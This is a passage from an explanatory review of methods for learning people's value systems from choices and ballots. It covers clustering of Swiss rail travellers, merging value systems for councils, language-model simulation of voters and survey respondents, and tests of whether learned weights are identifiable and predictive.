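Adding clusters tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted the Dunn index, a standard score for clusterings:

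score = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The method looks for the description with the highest score, but only among those whose grounding is as coherent as possible.

### Assigning and fitting in turn

The learner doesn't know the clusters or their weights at the start, and it needs each to find the other. It solves this by alternating between two steps:

1. *Assign.* Put each person in the cluster whose current value system best reproduces their choices. A traveller for whom the time cluster reproduces eight of nine choices and the cost cluster five goes into the time cluster.
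2. *Fit.* Adjust the grounding and the weights of each cluster so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities move closer to the choices of its members and to the value labels. This step also pushes the two most similar clusters apart.

Then it assigns everyone again with the new weights, and so on. Statisticians call this approach expectation-maximisation.

During fitting, the method adds a penalty for each value whose labels the grounding gets wrong. The penalty grows whenever coherence falls below the best level the learner has reached, which stops the learner from changing the meaning of a value to explain more choices.

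The alternation can get stuck because a poor first grouping produces weights that seem to confirm it. To escape, an outer loop keeps a few candidate solutions and repeatedly picks one to improve, favouring the better ones. Sometimes it first changes the candidate by deleting a cluster or creating a new one from about a tenth of the people, and by adding random noise to the grounding and the weights.

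### Results for the Swiss train travellers

The method reproduced 80.7% of choices with one value system for all 388 travellers and 84.5% with three. Coherence reached 100% in both cases, which was possible because a single rule had made all the value labels. The table gives averages over ten runs with three clusters.

| | Comfort cluster | Time cluster | Cost cluster | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
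| People | 262 | 88 | 38 | 388 |
| Weight on time | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.05 | |
| Weight on cost | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 | |
| Weight on comfort | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.06 | |
| Choices reproduced | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Travelling on business | 6% | 23% | 3% | 9% |
| Travelling to shop | 9% | 3% | 16% | 8% |
| Commuting | 31% | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| Travelling for leisure | 55% | 49% | 61% | 54% |
| Access to a car | 37% | 43% | 31% | 38% |

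Conciseness was 0.43, so any two of the value systems would favour different routes in at least 43% of the comparisons. (The text of the paper gives 46%.)

Going from one cluster to three raises representativeness by 3.8 percentage points, or about a third of a choice per person, and some of this gain may not reflect real differences in priorities. Suppose two value systems favour different trains in four of a person's nine questions, and the person answers those four at random. Each value system will match two of the four answers on average, but the better match will average 2.75. Assigning people to their best-matching cluster would then raise representativeness by 8 percentage points without any real difference in priorities. Real travellers don't answer at random, so the effect is probably smaller here, but it could still explain part of the gain. Scoring the clusters on choices left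 out of the fitting would show how much of the gain is real, but the paper doesn't describe such a test.

The trip purposes are better evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because the clustering algorithm never used them. Business travellers were about two and a half times as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, which fits Vrtic and Axhausen's finding that business travellers would pay far more than commuters to save an hour. People on shopping trips were almost twice as common in the cost cluster as in the whole sample, and people in that cluster had lower incomes.

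The match between trip purpose and cluster is loose, though. About 20 of the 37 business travellers were in the time cluster, and most of the others were in the comfort cluster. Only about six of the 33 or so shoppers were in the cost cluster, so the shopping result depends on a few people. A railway company couldn't reliably tell travellers' priorities from why they are travelling.

The data didn't determine the number of clusters either. The algorithm used as many clusters as it was allowed, up to the largest limit of 12. Two clusters scored best but reproduced only 81.5% of choices, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three.

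### What a weight of 0.92 means

There are two reasons to doubt that two-thirds of Swiss rail travellers care about almost nothing except comfort.

A value's weight depends on the units of the scores it multiplies. In a 2026 article, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of two car routes. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and costs 2.0 in fuel, and the highway takes 2.1 and costs 1.2. A driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel has totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so she prefers the highway. If the time units are hours and we convert them to minutes, the totals become −218 and −253, and a driver with the same weights prefers the city. In the train model, the learner chooses the scale of each value's scores, so a large weight on comfort may partly mean that the comfort scores are close together.

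The other reason is that 28% of the pairs had no comfort label. The learner calculates each route's comfort score from all four attributes, including time and cost. In the unlabelled pairs, it could label whichever route people tended to choose as more comfortable, whatever their reason for choosing it. The comfort cluster may therefore mix people who like comfort with people whose choices the other two values don't explain.

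### Learning the grounding and the weights together

The supplement to the 2025 paper compares several ways of learning from the same data:

| Method | Value systems | Choices reproduced | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values, only overall choices | 1 | 96.4% | About 50% or less for every value |
| Values, with a weak penalty for wrong labels | 1 | 89.5% | 64% time, 90% cost, 95% comfort |
| Grounding and weights together | 3 | 84.5% | 100% |
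| Grounding and weights together | 1 | 80.7% | 100% |
| Grounding first, weights afterwards | 1 | 75.0% | 100% |

Models that follow the value labels more closely reproduce fewer choices. The model with a weak penalty scored almost nine points higher than the equivalent strict one, but it got more than a third of the labels for time wrong, treating a slower train as the more time-efficient one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain what people want, and that their method gives up some accuracy to gain an explanation.

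Explaining choices through values may reduce accuracy by less than the gap between 80.7% and 96.4%. The model without values uses one scoring function for everybody, so it would struggle to predict the choices of people with different priorities. But it may have memorised many of the answers, because its networks have about 2,700 adjustable numbers, there are only 3,492 choices, and each person compared different pairs of routes.

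The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the grounding and the weights were learned in sequence or together. The two-step version fitted the grounding until it reproduced every label, froze it, and then searched for the best weights. It trained for far longer than the joint version, but the share of choices it reproduced was 5.7 percentage points lower.

The example with options X, Y and Z from the first section explains the difference. The scores are (1, 0) for X, (0, 1) for Y and (0.3, s) for Z. The person ranks Z between the other two on each value, so the labels allow s to be any number between 0 and 1. Overall, the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If the first value has weight w, this requires

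w > 1 − w, and 1 − w > 0.3w + s(1 − w)

When s is 0.3, any w between 0.5 and 0.7 satisfies both conditions. When s is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.625, and when s is 0.7 or more, no weight works. A two-step learner might settle on an s of 0.8, because the labels fit that value just as well as a lower one. Fitting everything together favors lowering s until some weights explain the choices.

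### Combining questionnaires with observed choices

The grounding and the weights don't have to come from the same people, however. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) treat them as separate tasks and point out that researchers could get the grounding from questionnaires and still learn value systems from observed choices.

Participatory budgeting produces many ballots but no labels for the values each project serves. A city could ask a sample of residents which of two projects does more for security, which does more for nature, and so on. The answers could be used to estimate how much each project serves each value, and the ballots to estimate how much weight voters give those values. The questions would have to be about the projects, unlike those in Schwartz's questionnaire, which measure people's priorities.

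The number of questions would be manageable even for the 95 projects on the Wawer ballot. If 300 residents each answered 20 questions, each comparing two projects on one of five values, every project would appear in about 25 comparisons per value. Several residents would judge some of the same pairs, so the city could also check whether they agree about what each value means.

The researchers can treat the residents' answers as labels, as the 2025 method does, and let the learner adjust the scores as long as they still fit the answers. They shouldn't fix the grounding before looking at the ballots, because the two-step version did so badly.

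The design still assumes that voters understand the projects the same way the questionnaire respondents did. Voters are a small and unusual group, so this could easily be false. The design would also produce wrong value estimates for the Wawer voters who seem to have wanted money for one school, since the projects' scores on general values would not explain their votes.

### Merging value systems into one

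Clustering works directly from people's choices. Sometimes researchers already have an estimated value system for each person and need to merge them, for example to advise a council. Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the merged value system with the smallest distance from the individual ones:

distance = (sum of wᵢ × |individual position − merged position|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The sum covers every person and every value, and wᵢ is the influence of person i. The number p determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose five residents rank landscape 1st, 1st, 1st, 2nd and 5th among their values, and all have the same influence:

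- With p = 1, the merged position is the median, 1. This gives the greatest total agreement and ignores how far away the fifth resident is.
- With p = 2, it is the average, 2.
- As p grows towards infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, so the position moves to 3, halfway between the two extremes.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first setting utilitarian. They call the last egalitarian because it protects the person who is worst off under the agreement. They merge the links between options and values in the same way.

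They tried the method on 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation, using rankings from Siebert and colleagues' combined method. The table shows each value's position in the merged ranking.

| | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| p = 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
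| p = 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| p = ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian result is uninformative because, with hundreds of participants, somebody ranks each value first and somebody else ranks it last, so every value ends up in the middle. One unusual person or one text classifier error is enough to cause this.

Both extremes of p also failed for the value-option matrix, and only the settings in between produced a usable one. With p = 1, every entry was 0, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the participants. The highest share was 45%, for the value "leadership" and the option "Municipality takes the lead". With p = ∞, every entry was 0.5.

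The choice of p can also reverse a result. Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the value systems of 34 European countries, which they had built from the European Values Study's questions on religion, divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples. The first two rows below show the weight of religion in each merged system, and the rest of the weight is on permissiveness. The last row shows the result of applying Serramia and colleagues' rule for choosing laws to the merged system in the second row.

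| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, countries equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Religion, countries weighted by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| Total for parenthood by homosexual couples | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

If we weight countries by population and use p = 1, Europe prefers permissiveness and the rule recommends permitting such parenthood. With p = 2, the rule recommends prohibiting it. At p = ∞ the population weights drop out, and the weight of religion is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. A policymaker could pick p to get the answer they prefer, so it would be safer to agree on p before seeing the results.

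Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 for a participatory budget with high and representative turnout, and p = ∞ for decisions that matter a great deal to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. When wealthier residents are more likely to vote, they suggest a value in between to give poorer residents more influence.

The last suggestion would work only by luck. A higher p gives more influence to whoever is furthest from the merged result, who might be a rich resident with extreme views. If too few poor residents voted, the direct remedy is to raise their influence, wᵢ. The ramps example has a similar weakness, because the person furthest from the consensus may object to paying for ramps.

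### Several agreements instead of one

When people interpret a value in opposite ways, a single merged system may represent nobody, so Abia Alonso and colleagues also suggest producing several agreements. In 2026, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues developed a method that does this for interpretations and weights together.

Each person has a set of weights, a table of how well each option serves each value, and two limits. The limits state how far an agreement may be from the person's own weights and from their own table. The method then proceeds in rounds:

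1. It links every two people whose weights and tables differ by less than both people's limits.
2. Each person's position moves towards those of the people they have links with, and back towards their own original position.
3. The method drops links between people who have moved too far apart and adds links between those who have become close enough.

The pull towards people's original positions weakens over time, so linked people end up at the same position. Each connected set of people is a group with its own shared position.

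People resist changes most on the values they care about. The loss from a change is

((agreed score − own score) / (1 − weight of the value))²

Suppose two friends both give private cars a safety score of 3, and the agreement raises it to 4. A friend who gives safety a weight of 0.6 loses (1 / 0.4)² = 6.25, while one who gives it a weight of 0.3 loses (1 / 0.7)² ≈ 2.04.

The method could protect privacy because it doesn't need a central computer that holds everyone's value system. But the tests allowed every participant to see all the others, so they don't show how well the method works when participants share information with only a few neighbours.

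Nobody asked the participants for their limits either. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the distances between all pairs of people and used the quartiles of those distances as limits, with the same limits for everyone. For the 876 people in the energy consultation who had written motivations, the results were:

| Limit | Groups | Average distance between members' weights |
|---|---|---|
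| First quartile | 45 | 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.08 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.25 |

The strictest limit produced one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. The researchers preferred the median, which gave most people agreement almost as good with far fewer groups. The eight groups ranked the six options differently. For example, one put becoming the country's sustainable energy supplier first, and another put it last.

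Agreements were closer to people's own value systems than the single agreement from Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. This is partly because smaller groups are easier to satisfy, and a group of one can match its member's value system exactly. The 2025 clustering method counters this effect by rewarding conciseness, but here the limits alone determine the number of groups. The limits therefore need a better basis than a quartile, and the obvious way to set them is to ask people how far they would compromise.

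A council could use such groups to offer different policies in different areas. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues add that the groups could help target marketing or election campaigns. Residents who explained their views to advise their municipality might object to these uses.

The same method divided the countries in the European Values Study into 11 groups when the limit was the first quartile, two when it was the median, and one when it was the third quartile. Of the two groups, one contained Italy, Portugal and most Eastern European countries and leaned towards religion, and the other contained most Western European countries and leaned towards permissiveness.

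According to Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, the religious group rated both divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples more favourably than the permissive group did. The country figures from Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest the opposite. In Georgia, where 94% of respondents called religion important, religious people averaged −0.50 on divorce and −0.71 on parenthood by homosexual couples. In Denmark, where 24% called it important, religious people averaged 0.53 and 0.25. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues probably swapped the two groups' scores.

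This analysis treats each country as a single participant, so the groups don't show differences within countries. In Switzerland, for example, the 32% of respondents who called religion important are in the same group as the other 68%.

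## Filling gaps with simulated people and language models

To estimate a group's value systems well, a learner needs people to compare the same options both overall and on each value. None of the ballots or surveys described so far contains both kinds of answer. A city could ask its residents both questions, but some researchers generate the missing data instead. They simulate people whose values they already know, ask a language model to guess what real people would choose, or write new options to match the values in a survey.

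### Simulated people with known values

Nobody knows a real train traveller's weights, so researchers can only check whether their estimates reproduce the traveller's choices. With a simulated traveller, they can compare the estimates with the weights a programmer chose. In a 2026 paper with Vamplew, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used simulated people to test an extension of their clustering method to tasks with many steps.

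Each option in these tasks is a run, meaning a complete sequence of situations and actions. A run's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores on that value. In the firefighting task, the values are professionalism (following best practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the driving task, a car crosses a grid of roads, and the values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps).

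The researchers built each simulated society in three steps:

1. They trained a program to act well under 50 evenly spaced sets of weights, using the true scores for each value. They kept the sets that led to the best trade-offs, which left five for firefighting and 14 for driving.
2. They created three agents for each firefighting set and two for each driving set, or 15 and 28 agents in total.
3. Each agent compared 200 pairs of runs overall and 200 pairs on each value. A simulated driver therefore gave 800 answers, while each Swiss train traveller gave nine.

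The researchers gave the learner half of these answers and kept the other half for testing. The learner also generated its own runs for the agents to compare. A city can't get new comparisons like these from old ballots.

| | Firefighting | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness, new method | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Representativeness, an existing preference-learning method | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Representativeness, the 2025 clustering method | 0.915 | 0.771 |
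| Value systems in the society | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters the new method found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |

The new method thus reproduced about 97% and 91% of the comparisons it hadn't seen. But the last two rows show that a learner can predict choices well without recovering everybody's value system. The method used at most six clusters to describe 14 kinds of driver, partly because it favours short descriptions and partly because similar weights give the same answer on most pairs.

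These figures are weak evidence about real people, because the researchers built the agents to match the learner's assumptions. All the agents in a task shared one set of true scores, so they agreed completely about what safety means. Their overall preferences came from a weighted sum, which is the formula the learner fits. The learner also had the correct list of values, whereas a real driver might have a reason that isn't on the list, such as avoiding the street where her former husband lives. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest studying value systems that aren't weighted sums or that change with context. Their only test on real data was the earlier one on single choices.

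Simulations are more informative when a method fails. The 2025 method reproduced only 77% of the drivers' comparisons, and a method that does poorly with hundreds of consistent answers per person is unlikely to do well with a handful of inconsistent ones. Researchers could learn more by breaking the assumptions one at a time and measuring how quickly the estimates get worse. For example, they could give a third of the agents a different idea of comfort, or make some agents ignore small differences.

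### Inferring budget votes from age, sex and education

Simulated firefighters contain no information about the residents of any real city, but language models might, because their training text includes a lot about what people want.

Damle and Faltings tested this on the 24 experimental files in Pabulib. In each, about 75 people had voted on 10 or 20 projects, with a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. They deleted the votes and kept the project descriptions and each voter's age, sex and education. Three openly available models from 2024 then predicted the votes and chose which projects to fund.

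The researchers measured how much support the chosen projects had in the real votes and divided it by the support for a benchmark selection. A simple algorithm made the benchmark selection by repeatedly funding the project with the most support per dollar. The models averaged 0.68 without the votes and 0.67 with them. Damle and Faltings conclude that language models can infer what a community wants.

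The similar scores could also mean that the models made poor use of the votes when they had them. In one example, a model with access to the votes stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, while the benchmark spent $481,400.

The study also lacks a baseline that uses no information about the voters. One of the files has ten projects costing between $9,000 and $320,000 and a budget of $500,000. Buying the cheapest projects first funds seven of them for $425,000, and none of the others fits in the remaining budget. The benchmark selects the same seven, so this baseline would score a perfect 1 on that file.

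Damle and Faltings also checked how many of the most popular projects the models identified. The table shows their results, averaged over the three models and three ways of prompting. The last column shows the overlap expected from picking the same number of projects at random, assuming overlap means the share of projects that appear in both lists.

| Projects compared | Average overlap | Random picks |
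|---|---|---|
| Most popular 25% | 37% | 25% |
| Most popular 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Most popular 75% | 66% | 75% |

The models partly predicted which projects would be favourites, but this could come from general knowledge, such as that people like computers for students. To find out whether the voters' details helped, the researchers would need to run the models again without those details.

### Predicting votes from earlier elections

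In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which proposals would be popular without using any information about voters. They wanted to help organisers sort through large numbers of proposals. Their data covered six votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw, and an earlier vote in the same city for each.

Asking a language model to pick the best projects from a list worked little better than chance. The researchers then asked it to estimate each project's votes and ranked the projects by those estimates. In one version they gave the model only each project's title, cost and location, and some background on the city. In another they added the most similar projects from the previous vote and their vote counts. For comparison, they trained conventional machine learning models on the previous vote.

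They compared the predicted and real rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 on average for a random order and −1 for the reverse order. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order. The table shows the results for Mistral Large 3 and the best of six conventional models.

| Vote | Mistral, no past votes | Mistral, similar past projects | Best conventional model |
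|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse 2024 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Wrocław 2017 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wrocław 2018 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Warsaw 2022 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Warsaw 2023 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Warsaw 2024 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Past votes helped most in Toulouse, where the model did hardly better than chance without them. In Warsaw it did well without any. It may have learned more about what people in Warsaw like, or it may have seen the results in training. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised projects from Toulouse or Wrocław, but they didn't test this for Warsaw.

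Adding full project descriptions raised Mistral's score in Toulouse from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered it in Wrocław from 0.43 to 0.33. Even with descriptions, a Toulouse shortlist based on the predictions would have needed at least 140 of the 183 projects to include all 72 winners.

The study is good evidence that a city's preferences are stable enough to forecast, but the forecasts can't replace ballots. A predicted total doesn't show which residents supported a project or what else they supported, so a learner can't use it to estimate any resident's priorities. Zambrano and colleagues also point out that a project the city has already funded would score highly again. A learner that treated the forecasts as new votes would therefore tend to conclude that residents' priorities hadn't changed.

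### Starting guesses for a new person

It is safer to use a language model for a first guess that real choices can correct. In the study of seven choice datasets, Arcanjo and colleagues asked a model about trade-offs in ordinary units, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour.

The researchers then converted the answers into the coefficients of a utility model. If a franc has a coefficient of −1 and the model's answer is 30 francs an hour, a minute has a coefficient of −30/60 = −0.5. After rescaling, these numbers become the centre of a prior, the range of plausible coefficients that the learner starts with and adjusts after each observed choice.

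The table shows how often the learner correctly predicted a person's choices before it had seen any of them, for 100 people per dataset. The "no knowledge" learner started with coefficients centred on zero. The last column is for a statistical model that researchers fitted to the choices of everyone else in the dataset.

| Dataset | No knowledge | Language model, task only | Language model, task and personal details | Fitted to other people |
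|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 26% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| London trips | 22% | 47% | 62% | 78% |
| New cars (US) | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% |
| New cars (China) | 36% | 45% | 44% | 50% |
| Electric cars | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer | 35% | 41% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 75% |

When the language model had the person's details, it beat the "no knowledge" learner by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains make the model look slightly better than it is, because that learner did worse than random guessing on Swissmetro and the London trips.

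Including personal details such as age and income lowered the language model's accuracy in four of the seven datasets. The model evidently captured more about choosing a car or a credit card than about how buyers differ, which is what a value learner is meant to find.

Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a researcher would have to survey to match the model. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the number was between about 6 and 40. On accuracy alone it was about six at most, except for beer, where it was about 65. The model was also highly overconfident. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range around each answer, they had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the learner could learn from them properly.

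This is the most convincing of the language model studies, because the researchers compared the model's guesses with real choices and with the alternative of asking a few people. It suggests that a language model is useful for the first few users of a new service, but that even a small survey soon does better. The same approach could supply starting weights for values, but someone would still have to link the values to the options.

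### Budget projects built from survey values

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, avoided the problem of linking existing projects to values by having GPT-5.5 invent a public project for each of 13 dimensions of the World Values Survey. It proposed a network of AI-assisted cameras for security, a website for tracking public spending for corruption, and a heritage festival for religious values.

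The voters were language models instructed to answer as a typical person from a given country. Each simulated citizen voted 20 times, choosing four of the 13 projects each time, so a group of five cast 400 approvals.

Xu and colleagues compared two of the 11,628 possible groups of five countries from a set of 19. They chose the groups whose simulated citizens gave the most similar and the most varied answers to the World Values Survey. The similar group concentrated its approvals on a few projects, while the varied group spread them much more widely. The pattern was the same with two other language models. The researchers caution that the groups also contained different countries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

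No humans voted on these projects, so the results don't show what residents of any country would fund. The projects also had no costs, which removes the trade-offs between cheap and expensive projects that make real budget votes informative.

Matching projects to values is also less reliable than it looks. People who care a great deal about a survey dimension such as migration can hold opposite views on it, and someone who wants less migration would not fund language classes for immigrants. A resident who values security may likewise dislike AI-assisted cameras. The voting instructions named each project's survey dimension, so the simulated citizens could respond to the label and ignore the project.

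The idea would be more useful with human voters. Researchers could write several projects for each value, hide which value each one represents, and ask people who have already filled in a values questionnaire to vote on them within a budget. They could then test whether people who score high on security choose the projects meant to promote it.

### How well simulated respondents match real ones

All the methods that use language models risk replacing a group's own views with the model's predictions of them. Suppose a researcher uses a model to fill in the paper ballots missing from the Józsefváros files, and the model fills them in as if older people cared most about safety. A learner would then find a group of older residents who put security first, even if the real voters wanted a park.

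Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found this kind of substitution when language models answered a survey as people with given backgrounds, a method called silicon sampling. Two small models answered 42 European Social Survey questions as respondents from 30 countries. When one model was given only a respondent's sex, age and birth year, its country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.03 for the typical question). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding details such as education and income did not consistently raise it further. The models' answers were almost unrelated to those of individual respondents. Averaging neighbouring countries' real results gave a more accurate estimate of a country's attitudes than either model did.

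Both models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models, including larger ones, on American data from the World Values Survey and an election survey. They measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated person's, and compared that distance with the distance to the nearest other real person, using the people who were hardest to match. A ratio of 1 between the two distances means the simulated people are as good as a second sample of real ones.

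On the World Values Survey, the language models' ratios were between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew each answer independently from the real percentages scored 1.16, and a statistical model that also reproduced how answers to pairs of questions go together scored 1.04. Both had an unfair advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. Stronger models and more reasoning sometimes brought the ratio close to or below that of the independent draws, but no language model beat the statistical model.

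This is a serious weakness for value learning, because a value system describes how one person's priorities fit together. A simulated population can have the right percentage of people who value tradition and the right percentage who value the environment, yet contain nobody who cares deeply about both.

Some results are more encouraging. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reviews earlier work in which AI-generated votes matched human choices more consistently for whole groups than for individuals. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scored simulated respondents on several properties of survey data at once. The best language model reached 0.81, about the same as a second sample of 100 real people (0.79). But the typical model reached 0.70, and even the best models were clearly worse than the second sample at reproducing the distribution of answers.

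The errors also tend to be systematic. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), models answering a survey about the arts marked far more things as liked than real respondents did. On an approval ballot, a simulated resident with this bias would support nearly everything, which would reveal little about priorities.

Giving the model a person's own earlier answers, instead of only their age and income, is more promising. Wang cites a 2024 study that built simulated people from interviews or survey answers. The simulated people's answers matched those of the real people 82–86% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) similarly gives a model a Baltimore resident's answers from 2025 and has it predict their answers to new questions. A value learner using this approach would ask each resident some questions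 and use a model to fill in only the rest.

Researchers who fill gaps with simulated answers should mark each one in the data file. If real and simulated ballots are in the same columns without labels, later users can't tell them apart and might cite the model's guesses as evidence of what residents want.

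## Checking the learned values

Nobody can look up a resident's true weights, so every check on a learned value system is indirect, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. An analyst can check without fieldwork whether the data determine the weights and whether the weights predict votes that weren't used to learn them. Going back to residents and finding out who never voted take more time and money.

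### Finding the range of weights that fit

Suppose a city scores each project on sustainability and safety. A park scores 1 and 0, and a set of security cameras scores 0 and 1. A voter prefers the park. If her weight on sustainability is w, her weight on safety is 1 − w, so the park's total is w and the cameras' total is 1 − w. Her choice shows only that w is above 0.5. Further choices narrow the range:

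| She prefers | To | Her weight on sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Park (1, 0) | Cameras (0, 1) | Above 0.5 |
| Park (1, 0) | Lit footpath (0.4, 0.9) | Above 0.6 |
| Cycle path (0.8, 0.6) | Park (1, 0) | Below 0.75 |

The second row comes from solving w > 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w). Together the three choices put her weight between 0.6 and 0.75.

If another annotator gives the footpath 0.7 for sustainability because it will get people out of their cars, the second row becomes w > 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w), so the voter's weight must be above 0.75. That contradicts the third row, so no weight fits all three choices, although her votes haven't changed.

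A program's output may not show how wide the range is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that she prefers the park to the cameras rises from 0.5 when w is 0.5 to 0.73 when w is 1. A learner that picks the best-fitting weight from this vote alone will therefore set w to 1, which means that she cares only about sustainability.

When there are several values and voters are inconsistent, an analyst can draw thousands of sets of weights at random and keep those that explain the votes nearly as well as the best set. If a value's weight runs from 0.1 to 0.8 among the remaining sets, there is too little data to estimate it. The analyst can then repeat this with each annotator's labels. If a range shifts sharply when one reasonable label changes, it mostly reflects the labeller's judgment. If no set explains the votes well, a label may be wrong, a value may be missing from the list,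 or people may not be choosing by a weighted sum of the values.

### Separating values from mistakes

More ballots would shrink the range only if we assume the voter tends to choose what serves her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function, which records how much a person values each outcome, and a hidden planner, which turns those values into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes.

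Their program starts with a huge advantage, because it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any reward function at all is compatible with that behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn it into exactly those actions. At least three explanations fit the voter who prefers the park:

- She values sustainability and votes for it competently.
- She wants the opposite of what she votes for, and reliably acts against her own wishes.
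- She values nothing and just marks those boxes.

All three explanations predict every ballot she will ever cast. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest one, as scientists often do, doesn't help choose between them. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a tiny addition to a program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third is probably simpler than either, because it doesn't have to record which choices are mistakes and how large they are.

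One objection is that the same argument would count against physics, where a preference for simple laws works well even though a law that merely listed everything that happens would also "explain" the universe. But physicists mainly want to predict events, and here the program can already predict everything. It lacks a judgement about which of the predicted choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

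The methods for budgets and consultations already contain such assumptions. They don't allow negative weights, and a higher score always makes a choice more likely, which rules out voters who act against their own wishes. These assumptions are reasonable and allow for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones. If voters tend to pick projects near the top of the list, the learned values will partly reflect the order in which the city listed them. If news of a burglary makes residents overestimate crime, the learned values will overstate how much they care about safety.

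In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to get around this problem by learning the biases from data. They tested the idea on simulated people who moved around small grids to collect rewards and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The method required either knowing the rewards in some tasks or assuming that people were close to optimal. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the method used a neural network to imitate planning, and the network's inaccuracy hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped.

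In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead train a program to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples where the goals are known. In simulated robot tasks this worked even when the demonstrations were poor. To use this method, a city would need some residents whose value systems are already known. The obvious source is a questionnaire, whose errors would carry over to the program. The method also requires people to behave the same way during training and afterwards.

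Schwarzer and colleagues also review what happens when researchers assume the wrong model of behaviour. The exponential formula behind the Bradley-Terry model reliably leads to the right decisions only if people choose their best option more often than any other. This condition probably holds for train tickets, but it is less certain for a ballot with 95 projects that few voters read in full.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. This might exclude the absurd explanations while still allowing for ordinary mistakes, although Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice.

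Liscio and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a reason to study what people write as well as what they choose. A resident who explains that she wants to protect the landscape is very unlikely to want the opposite. But writing is behaviour too, so her explanation helps only if we assume she means it.

### Predicting votes the learner hasn't seen

The usual test of a learned model is to hide some votes, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. How the analyst chooses the votes to hide affects what the test can show:

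- *Some of each person's votes.* This tests whether the estimated weights apply to that person's other choices on the same ballot.
- *All the votes of some people.* This tests whether the model describes people it has never met, which it can do only through what it knows about their group.
- *A whole later ballot.* This is the hardest test and the closest to how a city would use the weights, because the projects are new.

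If a model reproduces 95% of the votes it was fitted to but only 70% of the votes hidden from it during fitting, it has partly memorised the answers. If it predicts no better than a list of the most popular projects, it has probably learned what is popular but little about individual priorities. The measure of accuracy also matters, because a program that always answers "agree" is right 80% of the time when 80% of votes are "agree". Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "agree" and "disagree" votes, which gives this program 50%.

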